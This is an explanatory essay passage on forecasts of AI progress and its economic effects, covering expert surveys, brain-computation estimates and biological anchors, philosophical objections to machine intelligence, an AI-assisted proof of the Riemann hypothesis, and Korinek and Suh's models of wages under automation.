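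A second sample gave similar answers, however. In February 2026 the institute put a shorter version of the questions to the LEAP panel, which includes more than twice as many AI experts. In the rapid scenario, the AI experts' median growth forecast for 2050 was 6%, and a quarter of them expected at least 11%. The panel's economists gave a median of 4%. These economists put the probability of rapid progress at 20%, compared with 10% for the first group of economists, but both groups had a median forecast of 2.5% for growth to 2030.

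Some of the statistical choices hide disagreement about AI. The researchers had asked for full ranges only in the rapid scenario and overall, so they had to combine slow and moderate progress into one scenario. Disagreement over which of those two is more likely therefore counts as disagreement about economics. Economists disagreed most about how likely the slow scenario was, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 17% to 60%. But the median economist expected growth of 2.0% with slow progress and 2.6% with moderate progress, so even large differences in these probabilities would have little effect on growth forecasts. A rough calculation suggests that separating the two scenarios would raise the share of variance due to disagreement about AI from 0.3% to perhaps 2 or 3%, still far less than the share due to economics.

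The researchers also capped growth at 10% when they pooled the forecasts, to stop a few extreme answers from dominating. The cap makes little difference to the economists' results but affects the AI experts' results more, because it counts a forecast of 30% growth as 10% and so removes much of the difference between the boldest technologists and everyone else.

A more serious problem is that the rapid scenario sets a minimum level of AI capability but no maximum. One person may picture AI that only just surpasses people at most tasks, while another pictures millions of AI researchers working far faster than humans. Their growth forecasts would then differ because they had imagined different AI, but the decomposition would count this as a disagreement about economics. The authors accept that this could weaken their case against Cunningham. They think the effect is small because respondents'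 written explanations mostly departed from the scenario in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

That reply addresses differences among the respondents, but it does less to show that they were picturing what the technologists have in mind. The scenario requires AI to match people on cost, whereas Amodei and Aschenbrenner expect AI labour to be cheap and almost unlimited. It also covers only "most" tasks, and in many economic models growth differs enormously between automating most tasks and automating all of them. An economist could, without contradiction, forecast 3.5% growth for the rapid scenario and 18% for the economy that Korinek and Suh modelled. The survey can't show how many would, because it had no scenario in which machines do everything.

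The survey page may also have lowered forecasts. It showed a chart of past growth beside each question, and the authors suggest that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to those past rates. Someone looking at 45 years of growth that never averaged much above 4% may hesitate to forecast 15%.

Cunningham's account and the survey can both be partly right, because they cover different disagreements. Cunningham compared the boldest insiders with economists whose published estimates assume limited AI, and those groups clearly expect different technology. The survey asked more typical members of each profession about the same technology. It provides good evidence that most economists would reject the insiders' growth forecasts even if they accepted much of what the insiders predict about AI. Other writers have reached the same view by reading the arguments. *Why Economists and AI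 optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces the gap largely to production bottlenecks, which economists regard as serious limits on growth.

### What happened when the two sides debated

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people would disagree less after hearing each other's reasons. Participants estimated the chance that economic growth would exceed 15% in at least one year before 2100. Superforecasters began at 5% and AI experts at 25%. After the two groups debated, the superforecasters were at 2.5% and the AI experts were still at 25%, so the experts' estimate had gone from five times the superforecasters' to ten times.

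Moll's bet with MacAskill uses the same threshold, and MacAskill's side breaks even if the chance of such growth by 2033 is about 20%. The superforecasters of 2022 would have considered that probability absurdly high, and even the AI experts put the chance only slightly above 20% for the rest of the century.

A tournament leaves little time for any one question, so the institute later tried a more intensive method called adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out exactly where they differ. In this case, 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI spent 20 to 80 hours each working on their differences, and they did not converge. They mainly discussed whether AI threatens humanity's survival, so the result is only indirect evidence about growth. But it makes it hard to blame the gap on a lack of time or effort.

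### Starting beliefs

Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), by one of the sceptics, suggests that these failures may arise because the two sides held different beliefs before they considered any argument about AI. Someone who starts from the long record of growth near 2% a year will think 15% growth almost impossible, and will need overwhelming evidence to change their mind. Someone who starts from the history of computing, where tenfold improvements are routine, will need much less.

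Probability theory shows how such a gap can survive a perfectly reasonable debate. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies a person's odds by a factor that depends on how strong the evidence is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

The AI experts start with a 25% probability of explosive growth (odds of 1 to 3), and the superforecasters with 2.5% (odds of 1 to 39). If both groups saw evidence that was ten times as likely in a world heading for explosive growth as in one that was not, the AI experts would move to 77% and the superforecasters to 20%. Both would have responded correctly to the same evidence, and they would still disagree about whether explosive growth was likely. A few weeks of discussion rarely produces evidence that strong.

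The survey partly supports this explanation. Superforecasters were the only group to name historical growth trends as the main basis for their GDP forecasts. Some economists wrote that no developed economy had ever sustained double-digit growth, which is a reason to doubt forecasts of such growth before knowing anything about AI.

But starting beliefs cannot fully explain the tournament's results. If both groups had judged the arguments in the same way, their odds should have changed by the same factor. The superforecasters went from 5% to 2.5%, which roughly halved their odds. Halving the AI experts' odds would have taken them from 25% to about 14%, but they stayed at 25%. Perhaps the two groups disagreed about how good the arguments were, or perhaps the superforecasters were influenced less by the arguments than by seeing that other superforecasters had given lower numbers. These figures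 are also group medians, which can stay the same while individuals change their minds in opposite directions.

Starting beliefs are also open to argument. The record of 2% growth covers about 150 years in one rich country. Over several thousand years, world growth was close to zero until the Industrial Revolution and then rose many times over, so the longer record makes another acceleration easier to believe. People can debate which record is the better guide, and they can check how well each approach to forecasting has worked. Todd found that superforecasters underestimated AI progress between early 2025 and late 2026 more than AI experts did, so relying on caution and past trends worked badly for forecasting AI. The same caution has so far worked well for economists forecasting growth, which has stayed near its old trend while AI has improved enormously.

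This may be why people have changed their minds about AI more readily than about the economy. Patel and Erdil both moved their dates for advanced AI forward by many years in response to new models. Growth statistics arrive slowly and have shown little effect from AI so far. Technologists can say it is too early to see one, while economists can say they predicted this.

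## Whether a machine can do what the human brain does

Nearly all forecasts of human-level AI, whether for 2027 or 2050, depend on the assumption that a machine can do what the human brain does. A minority of philosophers and scientists have denied this since the 1960s. If they are right, labour will never be fully automated, however much computing power companies buy.

### Copying the brain, matching its power and matching its performance

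"Replicating the brain" may mean copying its structure neuron by neuron, so that a computer goes through the same steps. It may instead mean building a computer that performs as many operations per second as the brain, or building a machine that does the brain's tasks equally well by any method.

Only performance matters for automating work. A company buying a translation cares about accuracy, price and speed, and a program can provide all three without containing anything like a neuron. Performance doesn't require consciousness either. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines a task purely by its inputs and outputs. One example is reading a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, writing code that solves it.

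A machine can have one of these things without the others. A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any person with a tiny fraction of the brain's computing power. An exact copy of a brain would be a poor worker if it ran a thousand times slower than the original.

### The argument from physics

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, set out the usual argument that human-level AI is possible before rejecting it. The brain is a physical system, and physical laws determine how it changes. A computer can simulate any such system as accurately as anyone likes. A computer could therefore simulate a brain and, given the same inputs, produce the same outputs.

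The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that computers can simulate any physical system, but nobody has proved it. Carlsmith assumes something weaker, that a powerful enough computer can perform the brain's tasks. He says this view is widely shared but that he won't defend it. It seems a reasonable assumption, because nobody has found a physical process that computers cannot simulate even in principle. But Deutsch had a quantum computer in mind. If the brain relied on large-scale quantum effects, an ordinary computer might take impossibly long to simulate it.

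Landgrebe and Smith agree that the mind is physical, but they argue that simulating a brain requires the right equations and the starting state of roughly 10^26 particles, which nobody will ever be able to measure. They are surely right about the particles, but their objection applies to copying a brain. A developer doesn't need to know the state of anyone's neurons to build a machine that performs as well as a brain.

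Landgrebe and Smith also argue that machines cannot match the brain's performance. AI models learn from past data, but they say human life is "non-ergodic", which means, roughly, that an average over many cases can be a bad guide to what happens in one case over time. Their example is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average amount of money per player grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply a player's money by 0.9, so after 100 rounds a typical player has about half a percent of what they started with. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no amount of past data can prepare a machine for open-ended situations.

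People also have only the past to learn from, yet they cope with new situations. To rule out human-level AI, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that brains do this in some way that machines cannot. Their argument still gives a reason to expect AI to do worse in unfamiliar situations than in tests that resemble its training data.

Evolution gives a second reason to think human-level AI is possible. Natural selection produced the brain without foresight, by keeping variations that helped animals reproduce, so a blind search can find a design that works. Engineers can plan, which should help. But evolution had hundreds of millions of years, and however rarely it produces intelligence, we could only have arisen somewhere it did. The existence of brains is therefore good evidence that intelligence can be built from matter, but we can't infer much from it about how long engineers will need.

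### How much computing power the brain has

Carlsmith's main method was to count the signals that pass between neurons. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 to 10,000 connections, called synapses, for a total of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. He estimated that each synapse carries 0.1 to 1 signals a second on average. Many earlier estimates were much higher, but by one calculation, an average of 1.8 signals a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

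In the simplest model, a signal just raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by a fixed amount, which a computer can represent with one addition. This gives

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals a second × 1 operation = 10^13 to 10^15 operations a second

Real synapses are more complicated. One researcher allows 40 operations per signal to model how its effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. Learning also takes computation, as does working out whether a neuron fires. With allowances for these, Carlsmith's range becomes 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. He thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. Simulating every molecule would take about 10^43 by one estimate, but that would copy the brain in far more detail than its tasks seem to require.

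The estimate is meant to be enough computing power, but the minimum could be much lower. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you know is made of steel. You can work out how many bricks would replace the steel, but a better design might need fewer.

Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a brain that performs 10^15 operations a second performs about 10^24 by the age of thirty.

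| Operations a second | Carlsmith's view | Total over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Low end of the plausible range | 10^22 |
| 10^15 | More likely than not enough | 10^24 |
| 10^17 | High end of the plausible range | 10^26 |
| 10^21 | Less than a 10% chance that more is needed | 10^30 |

Computers have passed most of these figures. In 2020, a chip that cost about $10,000 performed 10^14 operations a second. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, performs about 4.5 × 10^15 at the low precision that Carlsmith guesses is adequate. OpenAI used about a third of a human lifetime's computation to train GPT-3 and about 20 lifetimes' worth to train GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4 in 2025, or 500 lifetimes' worth.

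Grok 4 could not do everything a thirty-year-old can. Either Carlsmith's estimate is too low, or today's training methods get much less out of each operation than the brain does. The second explanation probably accounts for a lot of the gap, because people learn to speak from far less language than a model is trained on, and they start with a brain that evolution has already shaped. Carlsmith had warned that creating the right software might be very hard, and that his figures did not imply human-level AI "anytime soon".

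### How biological anchors turned computing power into dates

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his estimates in her 2020 forecast, known as "biological anchors". She used several biological comparisons to guess how much computation developers would need to train transformative AI. One was the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. Another was the computation performed by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, which is vastly larger. For others, she assumed a neural network about as powerful as the brain and estimated how much computation it would take to train. She gave each guess a weight and calculated when developers would be able to afford the computation.

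If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, the calculation is

years to wait = log(computation needed ÷ computation available) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the required increase in effective compute at about twelve orders of magnitude. It reports that Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The required increase would take about 22 years at the first rate and about 12 at the second. Cotra's date was later than this simple calculation suggests, partly because she did not expect spending to keep growing so fast.

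In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalls that her model gave roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. By 2022 she had raised her estimates to 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of 2040. Her most important reason was that automating AI research might be enough to bring about transformative AI, because AI would then speed up its own development. The technologists who predict the earliest dates make the same argument. In March 2026 Cotra wrote, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, that the short-range predictions about software engineering she had made in January already seemed much too conservative.

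Most of the original error came from Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. Her main source was a study of image recognition, where the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She lowered the rate further because she thought progress on a narrow benchmark would overstate progress towards transformative AI. But efficiency improved faster at the frontier, where more easy improvements were left. With the corrected growth rates, a later version of the model gives a date of 2030.

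Critics objected at the time that AI needed more than computing power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, distrusted the biological comparisons and expected some new idea to make the calculation irrelevant. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* replies that no such idea has appeared and that AI has improved steadily with effective compute. But effective compute includes the effect of new ideas. Its 10.7-fold yearly growth combines a factor of 3.6 from more computation and a factor of 3.0 from better methods, which therefore account for nearly half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The critics were right that computing power was not enough, but they had less reason to think that progress in methods could not be measured.

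It is also too early to say that Cotra's estimate of 2050 was wrong. She defined transformative AI as software that could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast if people used it wherever that was profitable. Cautious economists, who don't expect such growth even from very capable AI, might think 2050 is too soon. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends the method as a way to set rough limits on the date, and it has worked better for that than for choosing a year.

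### Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

All these calculations assume that enough computation, properly organised, can do what the brain does. The best-known mathematical argument against that assumption uses a 1931 theorem by Kurt Gödel about formal proofs. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) defines a formal proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones. A computer can check such a proof line by line.

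Gödel considered any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and that a computer could list. He showed how to construct a statement, *G*, that amounts to "these axioms do not prove *G*". If the axioms proved *G*, *G* would be false. So if the axioms are sound, meaning that they prove only true statements, they do not prove *G*, and *G* is therefore true.

In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that this makes minds different from machines. He reasoned that a machine that proves theorems works from a set of axioms, so there is a *G* it cannot prove, but a person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that *G* is true. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. He proposed that the brain uses some physical process that no computer can simulate, which would make the argument from physics fail.

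The usual reply to Lucas is that a person knows *G* is true only if they know the axioms are consistent, and nobody could establish that for a system as complicated as a brain or a large AI model. A person can prove only that *G* is true *if* the axioms are consistent, and a machine can prove that too. Mathematicians also make mistakes and contradict themselves, so it isn't clear that the theorem applies to them. Even if Lucas were right, his argument would hardly matter for employment, because no job consists of proving the one statement that a particular machine cannot prove.

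Many people share a looser version of Penrose's view, that deep mathematics requires an insight machines lack. AI's proofs in 2026 are strong evidence against it. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. In March, when explaining why people prized such problems, the mathematician Terence Tao had said he expected that solving this one would take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate fields (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

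The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that within a day, the organisations responsible for Lean and its main mathematical library announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof. The result also weakens another of Landgrebe and Smith's objections, that AI scores highly partly because the answers have leaked into its training data. They make a good case against some popular benchmarks, but Claude cannot have found this answer in a textbook, because nobody had published a proof.

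The proof doesn't show that AI can do mathematics alone. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that he contributed more at earlier stages. No one can yet explain the proof. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof has to give people insight, and that AI's proofs have not. That is a reasonable standard, but it measures whether people can learn from a result rather than whether a machine can find it. People have learned from at least one AI proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof of a weaker statement, which human experts managed to understand. One mathematician called its implications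 "staggering".

Others now argue instead that AI lacks real creativity. Less than a week after the announcement, a fellow researcher made this argument to the mathematician Olle Häggström, on the grounds that AI has never come up with a question as good as Riemann's. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, dismisses this as moving the goalposts. Choosing good questions is an important part of research, and AI's record there is weaker. But almost no human has posed a question as good as Riemann's, so this is a strange test of whether machines can do human jobs.

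Williams suggests that the ability to prove such theorems may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. A model that can prove them might still struggle to plan a wedding, because no program can check whether the guests will enjoy themselves in the way it can check whether a proof is correct.

### Skills that nobody can write down

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that experts mostly don't follow rules. An experienced nurse, for example, may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say what she has noticed. The AI programs of the time consisted of rules that people had written down, so Dreyfus concluded that they would never capture such skill.

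Dreyfus was largely right about those programs. But modern neural networks learn from examples, so nobody has to state the rules. They can recognise a face or understand a mumbled sentence, although no engineer could write out how to do either. His argument was therefore an objection to a way of building AI that developers have since moved away from.

Dreyfus also thought that human skill depends on having a body and growing up among other people. A plumber learns by feel how far to tighten an old joint, and an office manager learns whom to ask for what, and neither leaves much of a record for a model to train on. This part of his argument has held up better, since robots have progressed slowly and models are weak at learning on the job, as he would have expected. Of the classic arguments against AI, his has the most bearing on employment, because it concerns what machines can do rather than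 what they are. But a robot can also practise tightening joints, and a model that watches an office for a year could learn who does what, so his argument is a reason to expect delay rather than a permanent barrier.

### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program can never be enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the symbols, follows the rules and passes back answers so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, though he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position.

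A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, rulebook included, might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do everything in his head, and still not understand a word. Philosophers still disagree about who is right.

Whether Searle's room understands anything makes little difference to automation, because his example assumes that the room performs as well as a native speaker. If a company could hire the room for less than a translator, the translator would lose the work. Understanding would matter only where customers specifically wanted it, as some might from a therapist or a priest.

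### The claim that learning human behaviour is intractable

A more recent argument is about performance. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues say they have proved that creating human-like AI by learning from data is computationally intractable, meaning that the time needed grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could handle large cases.

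They imagine an engineer who has examples of situations and of how people behaved in them. The engineer must find a program, within a fixed length limit, that picks acceptable behaviour more often than chance would. This standard is very low. If 5 of 100 possible replies are acceptable, random guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better.

The proof connects this task to a problem that computer scientists already had reason to consider intractable. Someone gives you a source of data and promises that either a short program predicts it perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. You have to say which is true. If the engineer had a fast, reliable method of learning, you could apply it to the data and see whether the resulting program beat chance. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that because the second problem has no fast solution,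 the engineer's method cannot exist either.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in this reasoning. The proof requires a method that can learn any data, including data scrambled by a cryptographic function designed to be impossible to reverse. But the engineer only needs a method that can learn human behaviour, which has a great deal of structure; people who play chess, for example, make legal moves. Such a method could work well even if it failed completely on scrambled data.

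Guerzhoy also points out that the proof uses no facts about people. If "human behaviour" were replaced with "the labels on a standard collection of photographs", the same steps would prove that image recognition is intractable, although neural networks learned to label those photographs over a decade ago. The steps would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

One possible defence is that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes the hard cases. Guerzhoy doubts this, because people have limited memory and do long calculations on paper. If the training data include the written steps, the learning problem may become much easier. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key that a person used to encrypt a message, neither a machine nor another person could predict the result.

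This is a convincing answer to the proof, but as Guerzhoy says, nobody has proved that human behaviour is learnable either. Van Rooij and colleagues call any AI that people can build in the near future a "decoy", because it seems to have human-like thought but doesn't. Even a repaired proof might not matter much for jobs, since a decoy that kept a company's accounts correctly would still replace an accountant.

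### Copying the brain itself

Brain emulation would avoid many of these disputes by reproducing the brain's own workings in a computer, but it is much further off. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of the connections between them since 1986. Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had yet built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations.

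Maps have since become far larger. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with roughly 500 million synapses. A human brain has more than a million times the volume of that sample. Simulations have also grown. In November 2025 researchers used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex of nearly 10 million neurons, though they built the model from general data about mouse cells rather than the wiring of a particular mouse.

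A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but it does not fully show how they affect one another or change as an animal learns. Even complete data might not be enough for scientists to understand what they were copying. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor from the 1970s. They could observe and alter every part of it, and engineers already knew exactly how it worked. The methods revealed interesting patterns but not how the chip processed information.

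Forecasts of AGI do not depend on brain emulation, because developers have built today's models without a wiring diagram of any brain. Emulation would become important to the forecasts if training stopped producing better systems, since it could in principle reach human performance without anyone understanding how intelligence works. Scientists have spent forty years studying a worm with 302 neurons, which suggests that this route would be slow unless AI speeds up the work.

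## Whether human work has an upper limit of difficulty

If the brain is a finite computer, there may be a hardest task that any person can do, and machines that reached that level could do all human work. Korinek (2023) applies this question to economics in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, an essay for the IMF's magazine that compares two views of work.

One view is that people can always move to harder tasks, as they have since the Industrial Revolution while machines took over simple physical work and then simple mental work. Another view is that the brain computes thoughts, feelings and actions from what it senses, and that even creativity and intuition are results of this computation. On this view, biology limits how much the brain can compute, so human tasks have a maximum difficulty, which machines will reach if they keep improving. In the slides for *Transformative Advances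 in AI and Implications for Economic Policy*, Korinek asks whether the brain's capabilities are "infinite or bounded".

Few economists argue that machines can never match the brain. One paper from the Austrian school of economics tries to prove that machines can never take over the role of entrepreneurs, but part of its case comes from other fields. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue from mathematics and biology rather than economics. Most economists who expect people to keep finding work are extrapolating from two centuries in which new work appeared. In 2017 a group of prominent researchers wrote that history books are usually a safer guide to the future than science fiction.

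Even if human work has an upper limit of difficulty, the world might never run out of things to do. Science could go on forever even though every scientist has a finite brain, because scientists divide large problems into parts. But each part has to be simple enough for somebody to do, so a machine that could do every such part could do the whole.

### Korinek and Suh's model

Korinek and Suh model both possibilities in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They divide work into small tasks and rank them by complexity, meaning how much computation each takes. Machines can do every task below a frontier that rises exponentially, and only people can do the tasks above it. On tasks below the frontier, one unit of machinery does the same work as one worker.

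Suppose that the complexity of the tasks machines can do doubles every two years, and that the share of work beyond their ability halves each time. After 20 years, or ten doublings, 1/1,024 of the work, about 0.1%, remains for people. Now suppose instead that the hardest human task is 500 times as complex as the hardest tasks machines can do today. Machines can then do all human work after about 18 years. If the hardest human task were a thousand times more complex than that, machines would need only another 20 years, so the exact limit has a limited effect on the date.

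Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In the last one, AI quickly automates most tasks but leaves some that machines never take over, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons.

| Scenario | Is there a ceiling? | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | No | Grows about 2% a year | Grow roughly in line with output |
| AGI in 20 years | Yes | Growth rises to 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
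| AGI in 5 years | Yes | The same rise in growth, but sooner | Collapse after about three years |
| Burst of automation | For most tasks | Grows as machinery accumulates | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

After wages collapse, a worker earns only what a machine earns for the same work. With Korinek and Suh's values, that is about 36% of the wage at the start of the simulation. In the two AGI scenarios, wages stay at that level even as output grows by 18% a year.

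### Why wages rise and then collapse

The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number that describes how easily one task can stand in for another. When it is below 1, a shortage of one task limits the output of the whole economy. Korinek and Suh use 0.5 in their simulations. With that value, and with units chosen to keep the formulas simple, output *Y* and the wage *w* are

1/*Y* = *a*²/*K* + (1 − *a*)²/*L*

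*w* = ((1 − *a*) × *Y*/*L*)²

where *a* is the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* is the number of machines and *L* is the number of workers. The table shows what happens with ten machines for every worker.

| Share of tasks automated | Output per worker | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
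| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1 | 9% |

At first, plentiful machines take over tasks that had tied up scarce workers. Those workers move to the remaining tasks, which pay well because the economy still needs them. But as automation continues, the same number of workers crowd into fewer tasks. Once more than 70% of tasks are automated, this crowding lowers wages by more than the extra output raises them. At about 91%, each remaining task has as many workers as each automated task has machines. Workers are then no longer scarcer than machines, so a worker earns the same as a machine.

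The fall in wages can come later and be steeper. When Korinek and Suh lower the elasticity to 0.2, wages rise until machines do more than 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85%. Rising wages in the early years of AI would therefore be weak evidence that wages will keep rising.

### Why the last 0.1% can matter

The formulas hold as long as workers are scarce, which in this model means that

*K*/*L* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

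In the 20-year example, the right-hand side is 1,023. If there are 2,000 machines for every worker, a worker earns nearly four times as much as a machine. With 10,000 machines per worker, a worker earns about 96 times as much, because the machines are of little use unless the last 0.1% of tasks also get done. If human work has a ceiling of difficulty and machines have passed it, no such tasks remain, and a worker earns the same as a machine however many machines there are.

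So wages depend on how fast machinery accumulates relative to the pace of automation. To keep workers scarce in the example, the number of machines has to double at least every two years, or grow by 41% a year. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, machinery grows by only about 18% a year in the long run. At that rate wages would collapse, even though some work always remained for people. Wages would grow fastest if the share of work left to people shrank by about 9% a year. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) also warns that wages may fall if automation is too fast, even if it is never complete. The speed of automation may therefore matter as much to workers as whether the difficulty of human work has an upper limit.

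Korinek and Suh also show that unlimited difficulty may not protect wages if something else, such as land or minerals, is in fixed supply. When they add such a resource to their model and give it a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years and workers stop being scarce after about 25, even with business-as-usual automation. In another version, AI also automates research, and technology improves so fast that wages rise again after collapsing. They did not combine the two versions, so the model doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

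Even if there is always harder work for some people to do, many others may be unable to do it. If each worker can handle difficulty only up to a limit that varies from person to person, machines will match some workers well before others. Those who can do the hardest work may become extremely well paid, while a growing majority earn no more than it would cost to have a machine do their work.

### The record of past job creation

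The historical case for optimism is that technology has always created new work as it destroyed old work. Korinek and colleagues cite estimates by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that partly support this for the United States. New tasks for workers appeared about as fast as machines took over old ones between 1947 and 1987, but only about half as fast between 1987 and 2017. The pattern had weakened well before language models arrived.

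In a lecture published as *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek argues that no economic law guarantees new jobs. For most of history, land was scarce and an extra worker produced barely enough to live on. Wages rose after the Industrial Revolution because the supply of machines could grow much faster than the number of workers, and the machines needed workers. If AI and robots can replace the workers too, this reason for higher wages disappears.

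Past machines also lacked general ability. A power loom could put weavers out of work, but it could not compete with them for jobs on the railways. An AI that can learn any job could take on new tasks as soon as they appear. Today's systems are not that general, so the historical record may still be a fair guide for some years, but it is weak evidence of what would happen after AGI.

Recent progress also casts doubt on the idea that people will move to harder work. Claude helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis before robots could reliably wire a house. This doesn't contradict Korinek and Suh's model, because they rank tasks by how much computation they require, not by how hard people find them. But it suggests that a mathematician whose work AI takes over may have to look for work that is more physical, not more intellectual. Korinek estimates that purely mental work makes up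 only 10–20% of the economy, so there is plenty of physical work.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) ranks tasks by how easily people can measure the results, which may be a better way to rank them than complexity. More computing power keeps making automation cheaper, but people can check the results only as fast as they can think and get feedback. Checking could therefore remain a human job after AI can do the work itself, though not a secure one, because competition pushes companies to use AI without checking its work.

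### What it would cost to replace people

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, argues that even if machines could do every task, some might not be worth the limited computing power. He cites an estimate, based on figures for early 2023, that the world's computers could perform about 10^21 operations a second. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 operations a second is more likely than not enough to match a human brain. If matching a brain takes that many, those computers could have matched about a million people. The supply of computing power has grown since, but a world with AGI could still be short of it for years.

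In Restrepo's model, a worker's wage cannot exceed the cost of the computation that could replace them. If an AI can do an architect's job for $30 an hour, clients will not pay a human architect more than that for the same result. Output grows with computing power, but the limit on wages levels off, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Yet Restrepo finds that total wages would not fall below their level before AGI if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If they did, a group of workers could do better by cutting themselves off from AI and producing as before. Wages can still collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because it starts with machines already doing 61% of tasks, while Restrepo's workers start with no computing power. Real workers who cut themselves off would also have to outbid the AI economy for land, buildings and equipment. Restrepo accepts that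 other scarce resources would weaken his result.

He also finds that the effect on wages depends on what delays AGI. If the main constraint is computing power, total wages rise smoothly as workers move between tasks. If computing power is plentiful but the right algorithms haven't been found, a breakthrough can cut the wages of a whole profession at once.

### Work that people keep for people

The economist Daniel Susskind gives three reasons why some paid work would remain even if machines did every useful task better than people. The first is comparative advantage. If the footballer Lionel Messi were also the world's fastest knitter, he would still do better to play football and leave the knitting to others. Similarly, it could make sense to use machines where their lead is largest and leave other tasks to people. But Susskind points out that although this guarantees people something to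 do, the work may not pay enough to live on.

People may also prefer that a human does the work. Computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997, yet chess has become more popular, because spectators want to watch people compete. Someone who is dying may want good care and also the company of a person who can feel for them. Some people believe only a human should make certain decisions, such as sentencing a criminal, even if a machine would decide better.

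Korinek calls jobs that society reserves for people "nostalgic", and gives priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. He thinks they could sustain demand for human labour indefinitely. But he and Suh also describe how such jobs might disappear. If AI judges were clearly fairer, it would be hard to justify keeping human ones, and people might one day be unable to tell a robot priest from a human one. Restrepo asks whether parents would refuse a sick child far better medical treatment because it lacked "the human touch". His argument is strong for medicine, since patients mainly want to get well, but weak for chess, since audiences come to see human players.

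Governments could also keep work for people by slowing automation. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, a government that wants wages to grow as fast as possible starts to hold automation back in year 14, and wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy gives up little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost all the output it could have had.

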